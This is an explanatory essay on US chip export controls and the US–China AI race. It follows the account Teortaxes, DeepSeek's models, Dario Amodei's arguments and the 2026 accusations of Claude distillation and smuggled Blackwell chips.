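# Teortaxes' critique of US chip export controls and of the AI race with China

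## The account, the chip controls and the idea of a race

Teortaxes (@teortaxesTex) is a pseudonymous account on X (formerly Twitter). Its author posts mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and the Chinese companies that build them, above all DeepSeek, a laboratory in Hangzhou. Since 2022, the United States has tried to limit the computing power of such companies through export controls, which ban or require licenses for the sale of advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Teortaxes criticizes those controls and also rejects the idea, often used to support them, that the US and its allies are in a race with China and must develop powerful AI first.

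Teortaxes' profile sums up the objection in one line, describing the race as "not USA vs China but humans and AGIs vs ape power centralization". AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. "Ape" is presumably a jab at humans as primates who fight over rank, and "power centralization" is the gathering of power in a few hands. On this reading, the opponent could be in the US government, the Chinese government or a company. The line also puts advanced AI systems on the same side as ordinary people, which is unusual because much writing on AI risk treats such systems as a possible threat.

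In this dozen-word slogan, Teortaxes does not say which governments or firms are doing the centralizing, how anyone would stop them, or what happens if the AGIs turn out not to be on our side. Opposition to chip controls does not follow from the slogan alone. It also requires the premises that the controls concentrate powerful AI in the hands of the US and a few American firms, and that this is worse than what would happen without them.

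Teortaxes also claims to have been a DeepSeek fan since 2023, the year the company was founded. That would be early, since *DeepSeek* (Schneider, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that even China's AI community rarely mentioned the company before December 2024. Having followed DeepSeek for so long makes the account useful to people who follow Chinese AI. Smol AI, a newsletter that summarizes AI news, tags it in its issues, and the essayist Gwern Branwen lists it among the links in a *‘DeepSeek’ directory*. None of this shows that any particular claim is correct, and Teortaxes, as a declared fan, is not neutral.

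### Why Washington chose chips

A language model is a very large collection of numbers called parameters. In training, a computer runs trillions of words of text through the model, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error slightly. Nearly all of this computation is multiplying large grids of numbers, and an AI chip is a processor built to do thousands of those multiplications at once.

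Training an advanced AI model takes many chips working together. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the model it released in December 2024. That would have taken a single chip about 318 years, but it took DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips about two months. The chips in a cluster must constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that advanced training depends more on clustering many chips efficiently than on how any one of them performs.

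A government that wants to slow a rival's AI development can restrict chips more easily than the other ingredients of AI. Methods spread through published papers and engineers who change jobs, but chips are physical objects that customs officers can count, and very few companies can make the best ones. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. The US could therefore restrict supply well beyond its own factories, though it needed allies to do so. According to CSIS, after American diplomacy in March 2023, the Netherlands agreed to restrict exports of its most advanced machines of the older, deep-ultraviolet type.

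The official reasons for the chip controls were mainly military. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the October 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office in charge of export licences, argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, run autonomous weapons and improve calculations for the design of nuclear weapons and missiles. It also cited surveillance of citizens "without regard for basic human rights". The Bureau justified controlling products rather than users by pointing to China's policy of military-civil fusion, which works to remove the barriers between civilian and defence industry and so makes it hard for a seller to know where a product will end up. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) similarly attributes the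 focus on chips to their value to adversaries and adversaries' armed forces.

### The rules from October 2022 to January 2025

The first rule took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. Exporters now needed a licence to send China a listed chip or a computer containing one, and the Bureau would review most applications with a presumption of denial. The rule also placed new controls on chipmaking equipment. American citizens and companies needed a licence to support the production of certain advanced chips in China, even when they could not tell what the chips were for. The Bureau also widened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign bodies to which exports need a licence.

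A chip counted as a listed chip only if it reached two thresholds. The first was a calculation score of 4,800, found by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip performed per second by the length in bits of the numbers involved. The second was a speed of 600 gigabytes per second for passing data to other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both, since it performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links run at 600 gigabytes per second.

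Nvidia needed to reduce only computing power or link speed, not both. Its A800, made for the Chinese market, kept the A100's computing power but cut the link speed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 adapted the newer and much faster H100 in the same way. Both chips were legal and still very good, because a skilled engineering team can partly work around slow links in software but can't make up for missing computing power that way.

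The Bureau closed this gap a year later. On 17 October, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that link speed was no longer a criterion. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded the old calculation threshold or a new one for "performance density", the calculation score divided by the chip's area. The density test stops sellers from offering smaller chips that pass individually and that buyers then combine. Exporters of chips slightly below the limits had to notify the government, which would decide within 25 days whether to require a licence. The Bureau also extended the licence requirement to sales anywhere in the world to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China. It added the Chinese chip designers Biren and Moore Threads and their subsidiaries, thirteen entities in all, to the Entity List.

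Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023), an analysis by a research firm that specialises in China, concluded that the A800 and H800 appeared to be banned, along with Intel's Gaudi2. Rhodium took the message to chip designers to be "don't even bother" building for China, because the rules would catch up. Nvidia still made another model for China, the H20, which scores about 2,370 on the calculation measure, roughly 15% of the H100's figure, and has a density of about 2.9. The duty to notify applied to chips with a score of at least 2,400, and to lower-scoring chips with a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay below both thresholds and could still sell it in China at the start of 2025.

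By then the controls had gone through two similar rounds. The Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* points out that the H800 had been on the market for nearly seven months before the US blocked it. Chinese buyers kept the chips they had bought.

A week before it left office, the Biden administration issued a much wider rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), in force from 13 January 2025, set terms for nearly every country. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, 18 allies, including Britain and Japan, were exempt, about 120 countries faced caps on the chips they could import, and China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could import none. The law firm Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) notes that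 the rule also introduced a control on the trained parameters, or weights, of the most advanced closed models. The Bureau's guidance, *Advanced Compute Resources*, gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule. They never had to comply, because the Trump administration told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised to rescind it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records. The diffusion rule nevertheless shifted the aim of the controls from Chinese weapons and policing, the focus of the 2022 and 2023 rules, to where in the world anyone could build powerful AI.

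Policy has moved back and forth since. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best chip, the H200. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, dated 2 December 2026, describes the controls as at a crossroads.

### DeepSeek and the fall of 27 January 2025

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. According to ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, an annotated translation of an interview with the founder, Liang Wenfeng, High-Flyer funded the whole lab, which had no plans to raise outside money and whose low prices had set off a price war in China. The lab had also committed to open weights, which means it publishes its models' parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them.

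V3 was a general-purpose model. R1, released on 20 January 2025, was a reasoning model built on V3 and trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. Within days, R1 ranked level with OpenAI's o1 on LM Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers, at about a twentieth of o1's price.

An older figure caught the public's attention. DeepSeek had put the training cost of V3 at about $5.5 million, by multiplying 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This leaves out the purchase of the chips, salaries and all the experiments before the final run. Outside estimates of the company's total yearly spending ran to hundreds of millions of dollars. Many people compared the $5.5 million with the entire budgets of American companies, which made it look miraculously low.

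Over the last weekend of January DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app on American iPhones. On Monday 27 January investors sold technology shares, and Nvidia closed down about 17%, losing nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company up to then. Investors reasoned that if good models need few chips, Nvidia will sell fewer. But R1 had been public for a week and V3 for a month, so the fall was probably a reaction to sudden attention more than to anything new about the technology.

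Some people in the policy debate took the same shortcut and treated DeepSeek's success as proof that the controls had failed. It is a poor test of the controls because, according to the Institute for Progress, DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 overwhelmingly on H800s and H20s, which Nvidia had sold to Chinese firms legally. Chinese insiders also still thought that computing power mattered. Schneider and colleagues translated notes from a closed meeting of researchers and investors on 26 January, the day before the crash, and one of its main conclusions was that demand for compute would remain strong.

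### The case for a race

The race framing is the view that the US and its allies must reach powerful AI before China does, and that policy should serve this aim. It rests on the forecast that AI will soon be able to do most intellectual work, including designing weapons and running cyber operations, which would give the first country to have it an advantage over all others. Supporters often add that AI systems may help build better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. A lead of a few months might then widen, and the country behind might never catch up.

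The rest of the argument concerns who would hold that power. Its supporters can distrust American governments and still make it, as long as they believe that elections, courts and a free press give people some means of correcting a government that abuses AI, and that a one-party state which already uses AI to watch its citizens offers far fewer. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, argued along these lines two days after the crash in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, saying he wants democracies to stay ahead. The worry, as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*, is that China could take "a commanding lead on the global stage". A participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, an online forum discussion, offers a different reason. This writer concedes that American thinking about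 how to control a superintelligent system leaves a lot to be desired, but says China often seems not to be thinking about the problem at all. That is an impression of Chinese policy at one moment, and such impressions quickly go out of date.

In this argument, chips are the one ingredient the US can withhold. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, told Semafor in *Debatable China chip curbs* that even the H20 was essential for training and running the best models, and that China could not yet make such chips at scale. By this reasoning, selling them would give away the US lead.

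Someone can believe in the race and still oppose the controls. Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser in the Trump White House, said on Fox News that if China stops buying American chips it will make its own, and could "jump ahead in the race for chips". Someone who doesn't care who reaches AGI first might also support the controls because they don't want to sell China processors for missile design, which is largely the justification for the 2022 rule. Teortaxes therefore needs separate arguments against the race and against the controls.

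The two camps are also closer than the profile line suggests. Amodei and Krishnamoorthi fear concentrated power too, but they expect it to come from Beijing and see an American lead as protection against it. A critic who shares that fear has to show that the lead itself is the danger, or that trying to secure it makes things worse.

### How far the posts can be relied on

Teortaxes argues mainly in posts on X, most of them short and many ironic. People who do not use X see these posts as a few lines quoted in a newsletter, or in archives that often omit the attached images. A post written as a caption to a chart can lose much of its meaning without the image.

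Two posts from late January 2025 show the difficulty. In one, Teortaxes shared an estimate of the computing power behind V3, adjusted for the model's design, and wrote, "ofc it checks out, Whale Will Never Lie To Us". The whale is DeepSeek's logo. The second half is probably a fan's self-mocking joke, though the wording doesn't make that certain, and taken literally it is a promise nobody should make about any company. In the first half, Teortaxes claims that DeepSeek's reported cost fits the model it published, which a reader can check with arithmetic without trusting either Teortaxes or DeepSeek.

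The other post concerned a rumour that DeepSeek secretly had 50,000 H100s, chips that Nvidia could not legally sell to China. Teortaxes called this a "conspiracy theory" and predicted that technically literate people would come to see those who spread it as frauds. The post is good evidence of what Teortaxes believed that week, but the surviving text gives no evidence of how many chips DeepSeek had.

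The profile line is hard to date, because the owner of an account can rewrite a profile at any time and X shows no history of earlier versions. The line also expresses only a general attitude, so only a dated post can show what Teortaxes thought of a particular rule or essay when it appeared. The account's anonymity is a limited problem. It hides credentials and employers, so readers can't weigh the author's expertise or interests, but they can still judge an argument about chip-hours or trade rules on its merits.

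## Amodei's essay on DeepSeek and the reply to it

Amodei published his essay on 29 January 2025 to answer those who thought DeepSeek had discredited the controls. He argued that if engineers can get more out of each chip, each chip is worth more, and the US has more reason to keep chips from China. Amodei runs a competitor of DeepSeek, so he had a commercial interest in the conclusion, but he gave enough numbers for readers to check much of his reasoning.

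### Was V3 unusually cheap?

Amodei starts from scaling laws, the finding that models get steadily better as developers spend more compute on training them. In his hypothetical example, a $1 million model solves 20% of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Better methods shift this whole curve, so a trick that doubles what each chip can do cuts the price of a 40% score to $5 million. He argues that companies then spend the same money, or more, on reaching a higher score, because a more capable model is worth so much to them. The fall in Nvidia's shares therefore baffled him.

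Amodei guessed that the cost of reaching a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, so a lab at the start of 2025 should have been able to match a year-old American model for a quarter of the price. V3 did not quite match Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o. Amodei put it about twofold behind on the scaling curve, which means that the American companies could have reached V3's level with half the compute they used. Multiplying the two factors gives eight, so a training run at an eighth of the American cost would have been normal progress.

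Amodei said only that Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train. DeepSeek's figure for V3 rounds to $6 million. If Sonnet cost $48 million, V3 was eight times cheaper, which is exactly on trend. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was only five times cheaper, which is slightly worse than the trend.

The factor of eight assumes a full year between the models, but by Amodei's own dates Anthropic trained Sonnet only seven to ten months before DeepSeek trained V3. A fourfold annual fall cuts costs by a factor of 2.2 to 3.2 over that period, so with the twofold gap between the models, the normal saving is about 4.5 to 6.3 times. V3 still fits if Sonnet cost between $27 million and $38 million. The annual rate matters more than the dates. In 2020 Amodei's team estimated that better algorithms were cutting costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate V3 should have been at most 3.4 times cheaper, and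 its actual cost looks like a real leap. Amodei thinks progress has sped up a lot since then, and the older figure leaves out hardware. But the fourfold rate and the twofold gap are both his own guesses, so the calculation only makes it plausible that V3 was an ordinary step.

An unnamed Chinese AI engineer, whose widely shared rebuttal of Amodei appears in Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, agreed with him on this point. The engineer wrote that any team with enough money and skill could have achieved the same results in 2024 or 2025, and that DeepSeek had pushed existing techniques to their limits without inventing a new kind of model.

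People disagreed more about R1. Amodei thought it less interesting than V3 because DeepSeek had mostly repeated what OpenAI did with o1. Both companies added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for good answers. Companies were still spending so little on this stage that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains, and several of them could briefly reach the same level. In the forum discussion *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a commenter found it strange that Amodei never mentioned R1-Zero, a version that DeepSeek trained to reason without first showing it worked examples. This omission leaves a gap in his account of DeepSeek's research but doesn't affect the calculation about V3.

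Searches of newsletters and post archives found no post by Teortaxes about the essay itself. The account's two posts from late January, on V3's compute and the rumoured 50,000 H100s, concern facts that Amodei relies on. Like Teortaxes, Amodei took the reported cost at face value, but he cautions in a footnote that outsiders can verify the model's size but not how much text DeepSeek trained it on. Training compute depends on both, so the check that satisfied Teortaxes shows that DeepSeek's numbers are consistent with one another, but it would not reveal whether DeepSeek had understated the amount of text.

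Amodei had repeated the rumour about the H100s in interviews, but he corrected it in the essay. The research firm SemiAnalysis had reported 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. In a *ChinaTalk* interview with Jordan Schneider (2025) on 5 February, Amodei put the number of H100s at about 10,000 and stressed that nobody had confirmed any of this. So Teortaxes was probably right to reject the number going around. The corrected version still includes thousands of banned H100s, though Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied with the rules.

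The blog post *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* accuses Amodei of using smuggled chips to deny that V3 was cheap, then forgetting about them when he says the controls work. Amodei's essay doesn't contain that contradiction, because he accepts the $6 million figure and uses the 50,000 chips to estimate that DeepSeek as a company had spent about $1 billion on hardware. The post's argument about motive is better. Anthropic had not yet released a reasoning model and charged far more than DeepSeek, so it stood to gain if customers and investors thought less of R1.

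### Millions of chips and two possible worlds

Amodei went on from the cost argument to predict that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have the chips, and wrote that only export controls could prevent China from getting them too.

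If China gets the chips, Amodei writes, the world will be bipolar, and the US and China will both have "countries of geniuses in a datacenter", his phrase for millions of copies of a highly capable AI system working at once. He doubts that the balance would last, because China has a large industrial base and could direct more of its talent and money to military uses. If China can't get the chips, the world will be unipolar, and only the US and its allies will have such systems. He says it is unclear whether the unipolar world would last, but that since AI can help to build better AI, a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

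DeepSeek's chips did not trouble Amodei because he thought smuggling would be much harder to hide on a larger scale. At $1 billion for 50,000, a chip costs about $20,000, so a million chips would cost $20 billion and five million would cost $100 billion. He argued that smugglers might hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. He also guessed that DeepSeek had a third to a half as many chips as the big American labs, and said it was not much shorter of resources than they were. So by his own account, the controls had not yet held DeepSeek back very much, and his case for them depended on their effect over the next two years.

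Amodei tried to distinguish DeepSeek from the Chinese government. "I don't see DeepSeek themselves as adversaries," he wrote, and described its staff as smart, curious researchers who seemed to want to make useful technology. He objected that they answer to an authoritarian government that has violated human rights and behaved aggressively abroad. In a footnote, he added that he wants to prevent military dominance and would like China to share in the medical and scientific benefits. Many Chinese readers were not persuaded. One wrote in a WeChat message, translated by Geopolitechs, "Blowing out someone else's candle won't make yours shine any brighter." A chip ban does harm DeepSeek's researchers first, whatever its supporters think of them.

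Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* identifies three ideas that became popular in US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: AGI is close, it will arrive suddenly, and whoever gets there first will have a lasting advantage. Amodei's argument depends on all three, though he hedges on the third. It also works only if the controls hold for long enough, the US government and American companies are safer owners of such power than the Chinese state, and trying to stay ahead doesn't make the technology itself more dangerous. His critics dispute different parts of this argument, and some accept the chip controls but reject the race.

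### Does a short lead decide anything?

The Chinese engineer, whose argument Geopolitechs gives in full, denies that anyone will get a lasting advantage. The engineer concedes that controls make it harder for Chinese teams to get the best chips and may delay some breakthroughs, but argues that capital, supply chains and Chinese hardware will provide ways around them over the long run. The engineer sees AI as more like energy or cloud computing than nuclear weapons. Researchers everywhere build on the same papers and shared code, the engineer argues, so DeepSeek could have reached R1-Zero without access to OpenAI's data. The engineer says that Europe, Japan and India will take part as well, and that the controls can change the pace of AI's spread but can't stop it.

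Amodei had already conceded much of that. When Schneider raised Nvidia's argument that a ban only creates customers for Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, Amodei answered that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. He called this "almost irrelevant", because he expected the decisive period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. Amodei's claim is about the years to 2030 and the engineer's is about a longer period, so both could be right.

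They mainly disagree about whether a short lead can have permanent effects, and the rebuttal is thin on this point. The engineer asserts that diffusion is irreversible under either a unipolar or a bipolar outcome, but doesn't address recursive self-improvement, the mechanism by which Amodei thinks a short lead could grow. Amodei doesn't estimate how fast that process would run. His case also depends heavily on when AI of this kind arrives, because by his own forecast China will probably have good chips of its own by the late 2030s.

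Theft could also erase a lead. The commenter in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* expected China and several other countries to steal the first such models almost immediately, but also gave the best answer to this objection, which is that they probably wouldn't have enough chips to run the models at scale. Amodei told Schneider that keeping the strongest models from state thieves for two years would be "quite challenging", but possible with help from the US government and from the models themselves. He also thought a thief could run a stolen model fairly easily but would find it much harder to develop the next one. If so, chips still matter after a theft, but the essay's unipolar world becomes a weaker kind of monopoly, in which America runs many more copies than China does.

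Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), a commentary published the same day, went further, suggesting that the controls may be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to economise. Amodei denied that the controls were the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations.

### What the lead is for

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and worries that advanced systems could kill everyone, accepted almost everything Amodei wrote about chips. He supports the controls, thinks DeepSeek is evidence that they work, and said it would be a major mistake not to enforce them. But he accused Amodei of "jingoism". As he read the essay, the head of a company founded to make AI safe was telling America to charge towards AGI and self-improving AI in order to gain a decisive advantage over China.

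Amodei's wording is more cautious than that, as Mowshowitz partly admitted. But he clearly prefers the world in which the American lead lasts, and he says nothing about the risks of getting there. Nathan Labenz, an AI podcaster, found that the essay uses the word "control" 24 times, always in reference to export controls. The words "safe", "safety" and "alignment" (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) do not appear. This is a strange omission for the head of a safety company who is forecasting AI smarter than almost everyone within two years, though a word count can't show what Amodei believes, and an essay on trade policy needn't cover everything.

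Amodei gave the missing explanation a week later, when Schneider asked how someone who had warned for years against racing had come to support the controls. He said the lead itself was a safety measure, because neither country could slow down without falling behind if they were level, but with a two-year lead the US might spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. He said he had long held this view but was talking about it for the first time, and he acknowledged that the plan "may be futile".

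This argument is better than the one in the essay, but the two are in tension. In the essay, the US uses its lead to build better AI and so extend the lead, whereas in the interview it gives up part of the lead to be careful. It can't use the same six months for both, and if AI speeds up its own development, a pause loses the most ground when caution matters most. He also told Schneider that two years was the largest gap he could imagine, which makes the essay's "commanding and long-lasting lead" hard to picture.

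The safety plan also needs somebody to make American companies stop. Amodei proposes legislation, since one law can bind Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, whereas no authority can bind both the US and China. Yet he agreed in the same interview that opponents of such laws are "absolutely correct" to warn that China will jump ahead if the US slows down. He hoped that a US lead would make that warning unpersuasive. But politicians who have heard for years that they are in a race may not feel far enough ahead to legislate, however large the lead is.

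One possible reply is that China regulates AI too. Around the end of January 2025, an X user named Simeon claimed that China had the world's strictest AI rules in force and that they delayed model releases. Teortaxes was sceptical, asking "how do we know about enforcement?" and suggesting that companies simply apply a filter and receive approval. Simeon answered that he had spoken to relevant people there. Although the exchange doesn't settle anything about Chinese regulation, it shows Teortaxes questioning a claim he could have used to argue against the race framing.

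Mowshowitz and Amodei also differed over how much China would agree to. Amodei understood that American officials had found little Chinese interest in talks on AI safety. He thought treaties might make things 10% safer, and that only compelling evidence of danger to every country would get the two powers to stop. Mowshowitz thought it a good sign that DeepSeek had signed a Chinese set of safety commitments, though he called the document symbolic. Neither had much evidence, but the question is important for the race argument because, if an agreement is possible, a policy of staying ahead could prevent it.

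### Who would hold the power

"Unipolar" and "bipolar" both treat a country as a single actor, which Mowshowitz questioned in his response to the essay. Several American companies, or a mixture of American and Chinese ones, might have powerful AI at the same time, and it isn't obvious that governments would control the companies rather than the other way round. This objection comes closest to Teortaxes' profile line about the centralization of power, because keeping chips from China affects which countries have powerful AI but doesn't determine who in the US will control it.

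Amodei told Schneider that American companies could share the benefits by renting their models to Chinese users for developing drugs or producing energy, while blocking requests to do with hydrogen bombs or tracking submarines. In the long run he wanted an international system of governance that the US would negotiate from a position of strength. China would get the medicines, but an American company, or a government backing it, would decide which requests to answer. Readers who trust those institutions may find the arrangement generous, but someone who shares the outlook of Teortaxes' profile would probably see it as an outcome to avoid.

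A year later, Amodei addressed some of this in "The Adolescence of Technology", published on 26 January 2026. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Kahn (2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei's position on China had, if anything, hardened. He opposed selling chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the Chinese Communist Party. He likened defending such sales as a way to spread American technology to arming North Korea and boasting that Boeing had made the missile casings.

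But he now listed others who might use AI to seize power. He put the Party first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other autocracies, and AI companies. He opposed any mass surveillance or mass propaganda by democratic governments against their own people, and wanted the public to watch AI companies and their ties to government closely. He still wants the US to be ahead, but with limits on what it may do with the lead.

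In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz again agreed with Amodei about the chips ("It really is this simple") and disliked the "aggressively adversarial framing". Amodei had warned that countries could use AI to gain power over others, and Mowshowitz replied that the US was the country most likely to try. He also thought there was less than a 10% chance that AI as powerful as Amodei described would arrive by the end of 2027, so his support for the controls did not depend on Amodei's dates.

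Spreading powerful AI widely has dangers of its own. Amodei objected to the idea that many AI systems could keep each other in check, because companies train them in similar ways and they may all go wrong together. In January 2025, Mowshowitz had complained more harshly that none of the people who want AGI with open weights and no collective means of controlling it had explained how this would end well for humans. He named nobody, and nothing connects the complaint to Teortaxes in particular. Anyone who opposes the concentration of AI in a few hands still has to answer it, because preventing anyone from dominating may also leave nobody able to stop a dangerous system.

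Amodei has since become less confident that policies like the chip controls will be enough. A later essay of his cites Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic restricted in 2026 because of its hacking ability. In it, he wrote that export controls, transparency laws and the collection of data on jobs had seemed to be all that was possible, but that they "are not enough."

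## The accusations against Chinese labs in 2026 and the policy around them

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic announced that DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs had used fake accounts to train their models on answers from its model Claude. The same day, a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Nvidia chips that require a licence to ship to China. Teortaxes thought DeepSeek's part in the use of fake accounts was tiny and did not believe the accusation about the chips.

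The accusations are a useful test of two objections to the race framing. One is that it wrongly treats Chinese labs as a national team. The other is that talk of a race produces hawkish policy, meaning measures that restrict or cut off China's AI sector as a security threat.

### Sixteen million exchanges

Distillation means training a model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many prompts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic called this a legitimate method that labs routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. But it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to get around its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China, and of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude in total.

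| Lab | Exchanges | Share of total | What the lab wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 0.9% | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 20.5% | Coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 78.5% | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic said it had identified the labs with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and signs of the infrastructure behind the requests, in some cases with confirmation from other companies. It said it had also traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. It did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the word of a competitor that also campaigns for chip controls. Its description of MiniMax's operation is the most detailed. Anthropic said it watched the operation while it was running and saw MiniMax move nearly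 half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

### Three Alpaca datasets

On 24 February, Teortaxes put DeepSeek's part at about "3 alpaca datasets". Alpaca, a small chatbot that Stanford researchers made in March 2023, was itself a product of distillation. The researchers took 175 sample tasks that people had written for an earlier project called Self-Instruct, had an OpenAI model produce 52,002 more with answers, and trained one of Meta's open models on the result. The data cost them less than $500, and Alpaca became famous for showing how cheaply a university could make a model follow instructions.

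Three Alpaca datasets contain about 156,000 examples, so the comparison is accurate as a count. It also shows how small DeepSeek's share of the exchanges was, at less than 1%, which is not apparent from the headline figure. Just Security, a law and policy site, argued that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone" and cited the 16 million exchanges and 24,000 accounts of all three labs together. The Claude figures only weakly support that argument in DeepSeek's case.

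But the number of examples is a poor measure of what a lab can learn from them. Alpaca's answers are mostly a few sentences long, whereas DeepSeek asked Claude to write out its reasoning step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and a lab can use such grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples in the main fine-tuning stage of R1, and found that the same examples could teach much smaller models to reason. 150,000 good examples would be nearly a fifth of that total. Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's prompts, so it is unclear which model they could have helped.

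The money involved was trivial in any case. If Claude's answers averaged 2,000 tokens (word fragments), DeepSeek obtained 300 million tokens. At $25 per million, the price Tom's Hardware gives for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, those tokens would cost about $7,500.

The 150,000 exchanges also include only those that Anthropic found on its own service. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House committee on China that DeepSeek employees had developed ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces that accusation back to R1, when OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting reasoning that OpenAI's models normally hide. Three Alpaca datasets' worth of exchanges is therefore a minimum for DeepSeek's distillation of American models, and nobody has published a total.

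Nathan Lambert, the AI researcher who writes Interconnects, examined how much such data helps. A reader commenting on Interconnects summarized his finding as a real but mixed effect on Chinese labs in general and negligible use by DeepSeek. The reader also objected that rules on how models may learn should apply to every country's companies or to none.

Teortaxes sensibly declined to defend Moonshot and MiniMax. The Alpaca comparison would not have helped them, because by that measure Moonshot took the equivalent of about 65 Alpaca datasets and MiniMax 250.

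### The Blackwell chips

The claim that DeepSeek had Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation after Hopper, was already two months old in February. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report that smugglers had installed Blackwells in data centres abroad, waited for inspectors to approve them, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and that it "seems far-fetched".

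The US official went further, saying in the Reuters story carried by Arab News that the chips were at a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia and predicting that DeepSeek would remove technical signs of their use before releasing the model. The official would not explain how the government knew, or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. With so little evidence, disbelief was reasonable. The official expected the release as soon as the following week, but DeepSeek did not release V4 until 24 April, according to Fortune (2026).

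At first the launch seemed to support the doubters. DeepSeek said it had used Huawei's Ascend chips in training, and Tom's Hardware wrote that V4 "sidesteps that supply chain entirely", which was more than either company had claimed. According to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, Huawei said only that its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller version, and DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips.

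Will DePue published much better evidence on 12 November in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, a developer fills the model with random numbers, which a chip calculates from a starting value called a seed. The numbers also depend on how the chip divides the work among its cores (148 or 152 on the Blackwell chips). Training alters the numbers but leaves faint traces of the originals. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, anyone can look for a combination of seed and chip layout that reproduces those traces.

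DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations. In a search that large, the best accidental match should reach about 8 sigma, or 8 standard deviations above random variation. For V4 and four other recent Chinese models, the strongest matches were all to Blackwell and ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. DeepSeek's V3 matched Hopper, as expected. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and DePue reproduced the match for V4-Flash on physical Blackwell chips.

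This identifies only the chips that produced the starting numbers. A lab could in theory start a model on one kind of chip and train it on another, and Huawei's chips may well have done part of the work on V4-Flash. But few labs would have a reason to do all of the training on different chips. Unemployment Labs estimates that training V4-Pro, the larger version, on Blackwells would have taken 2,000 to 2,500 of them for two to three months.

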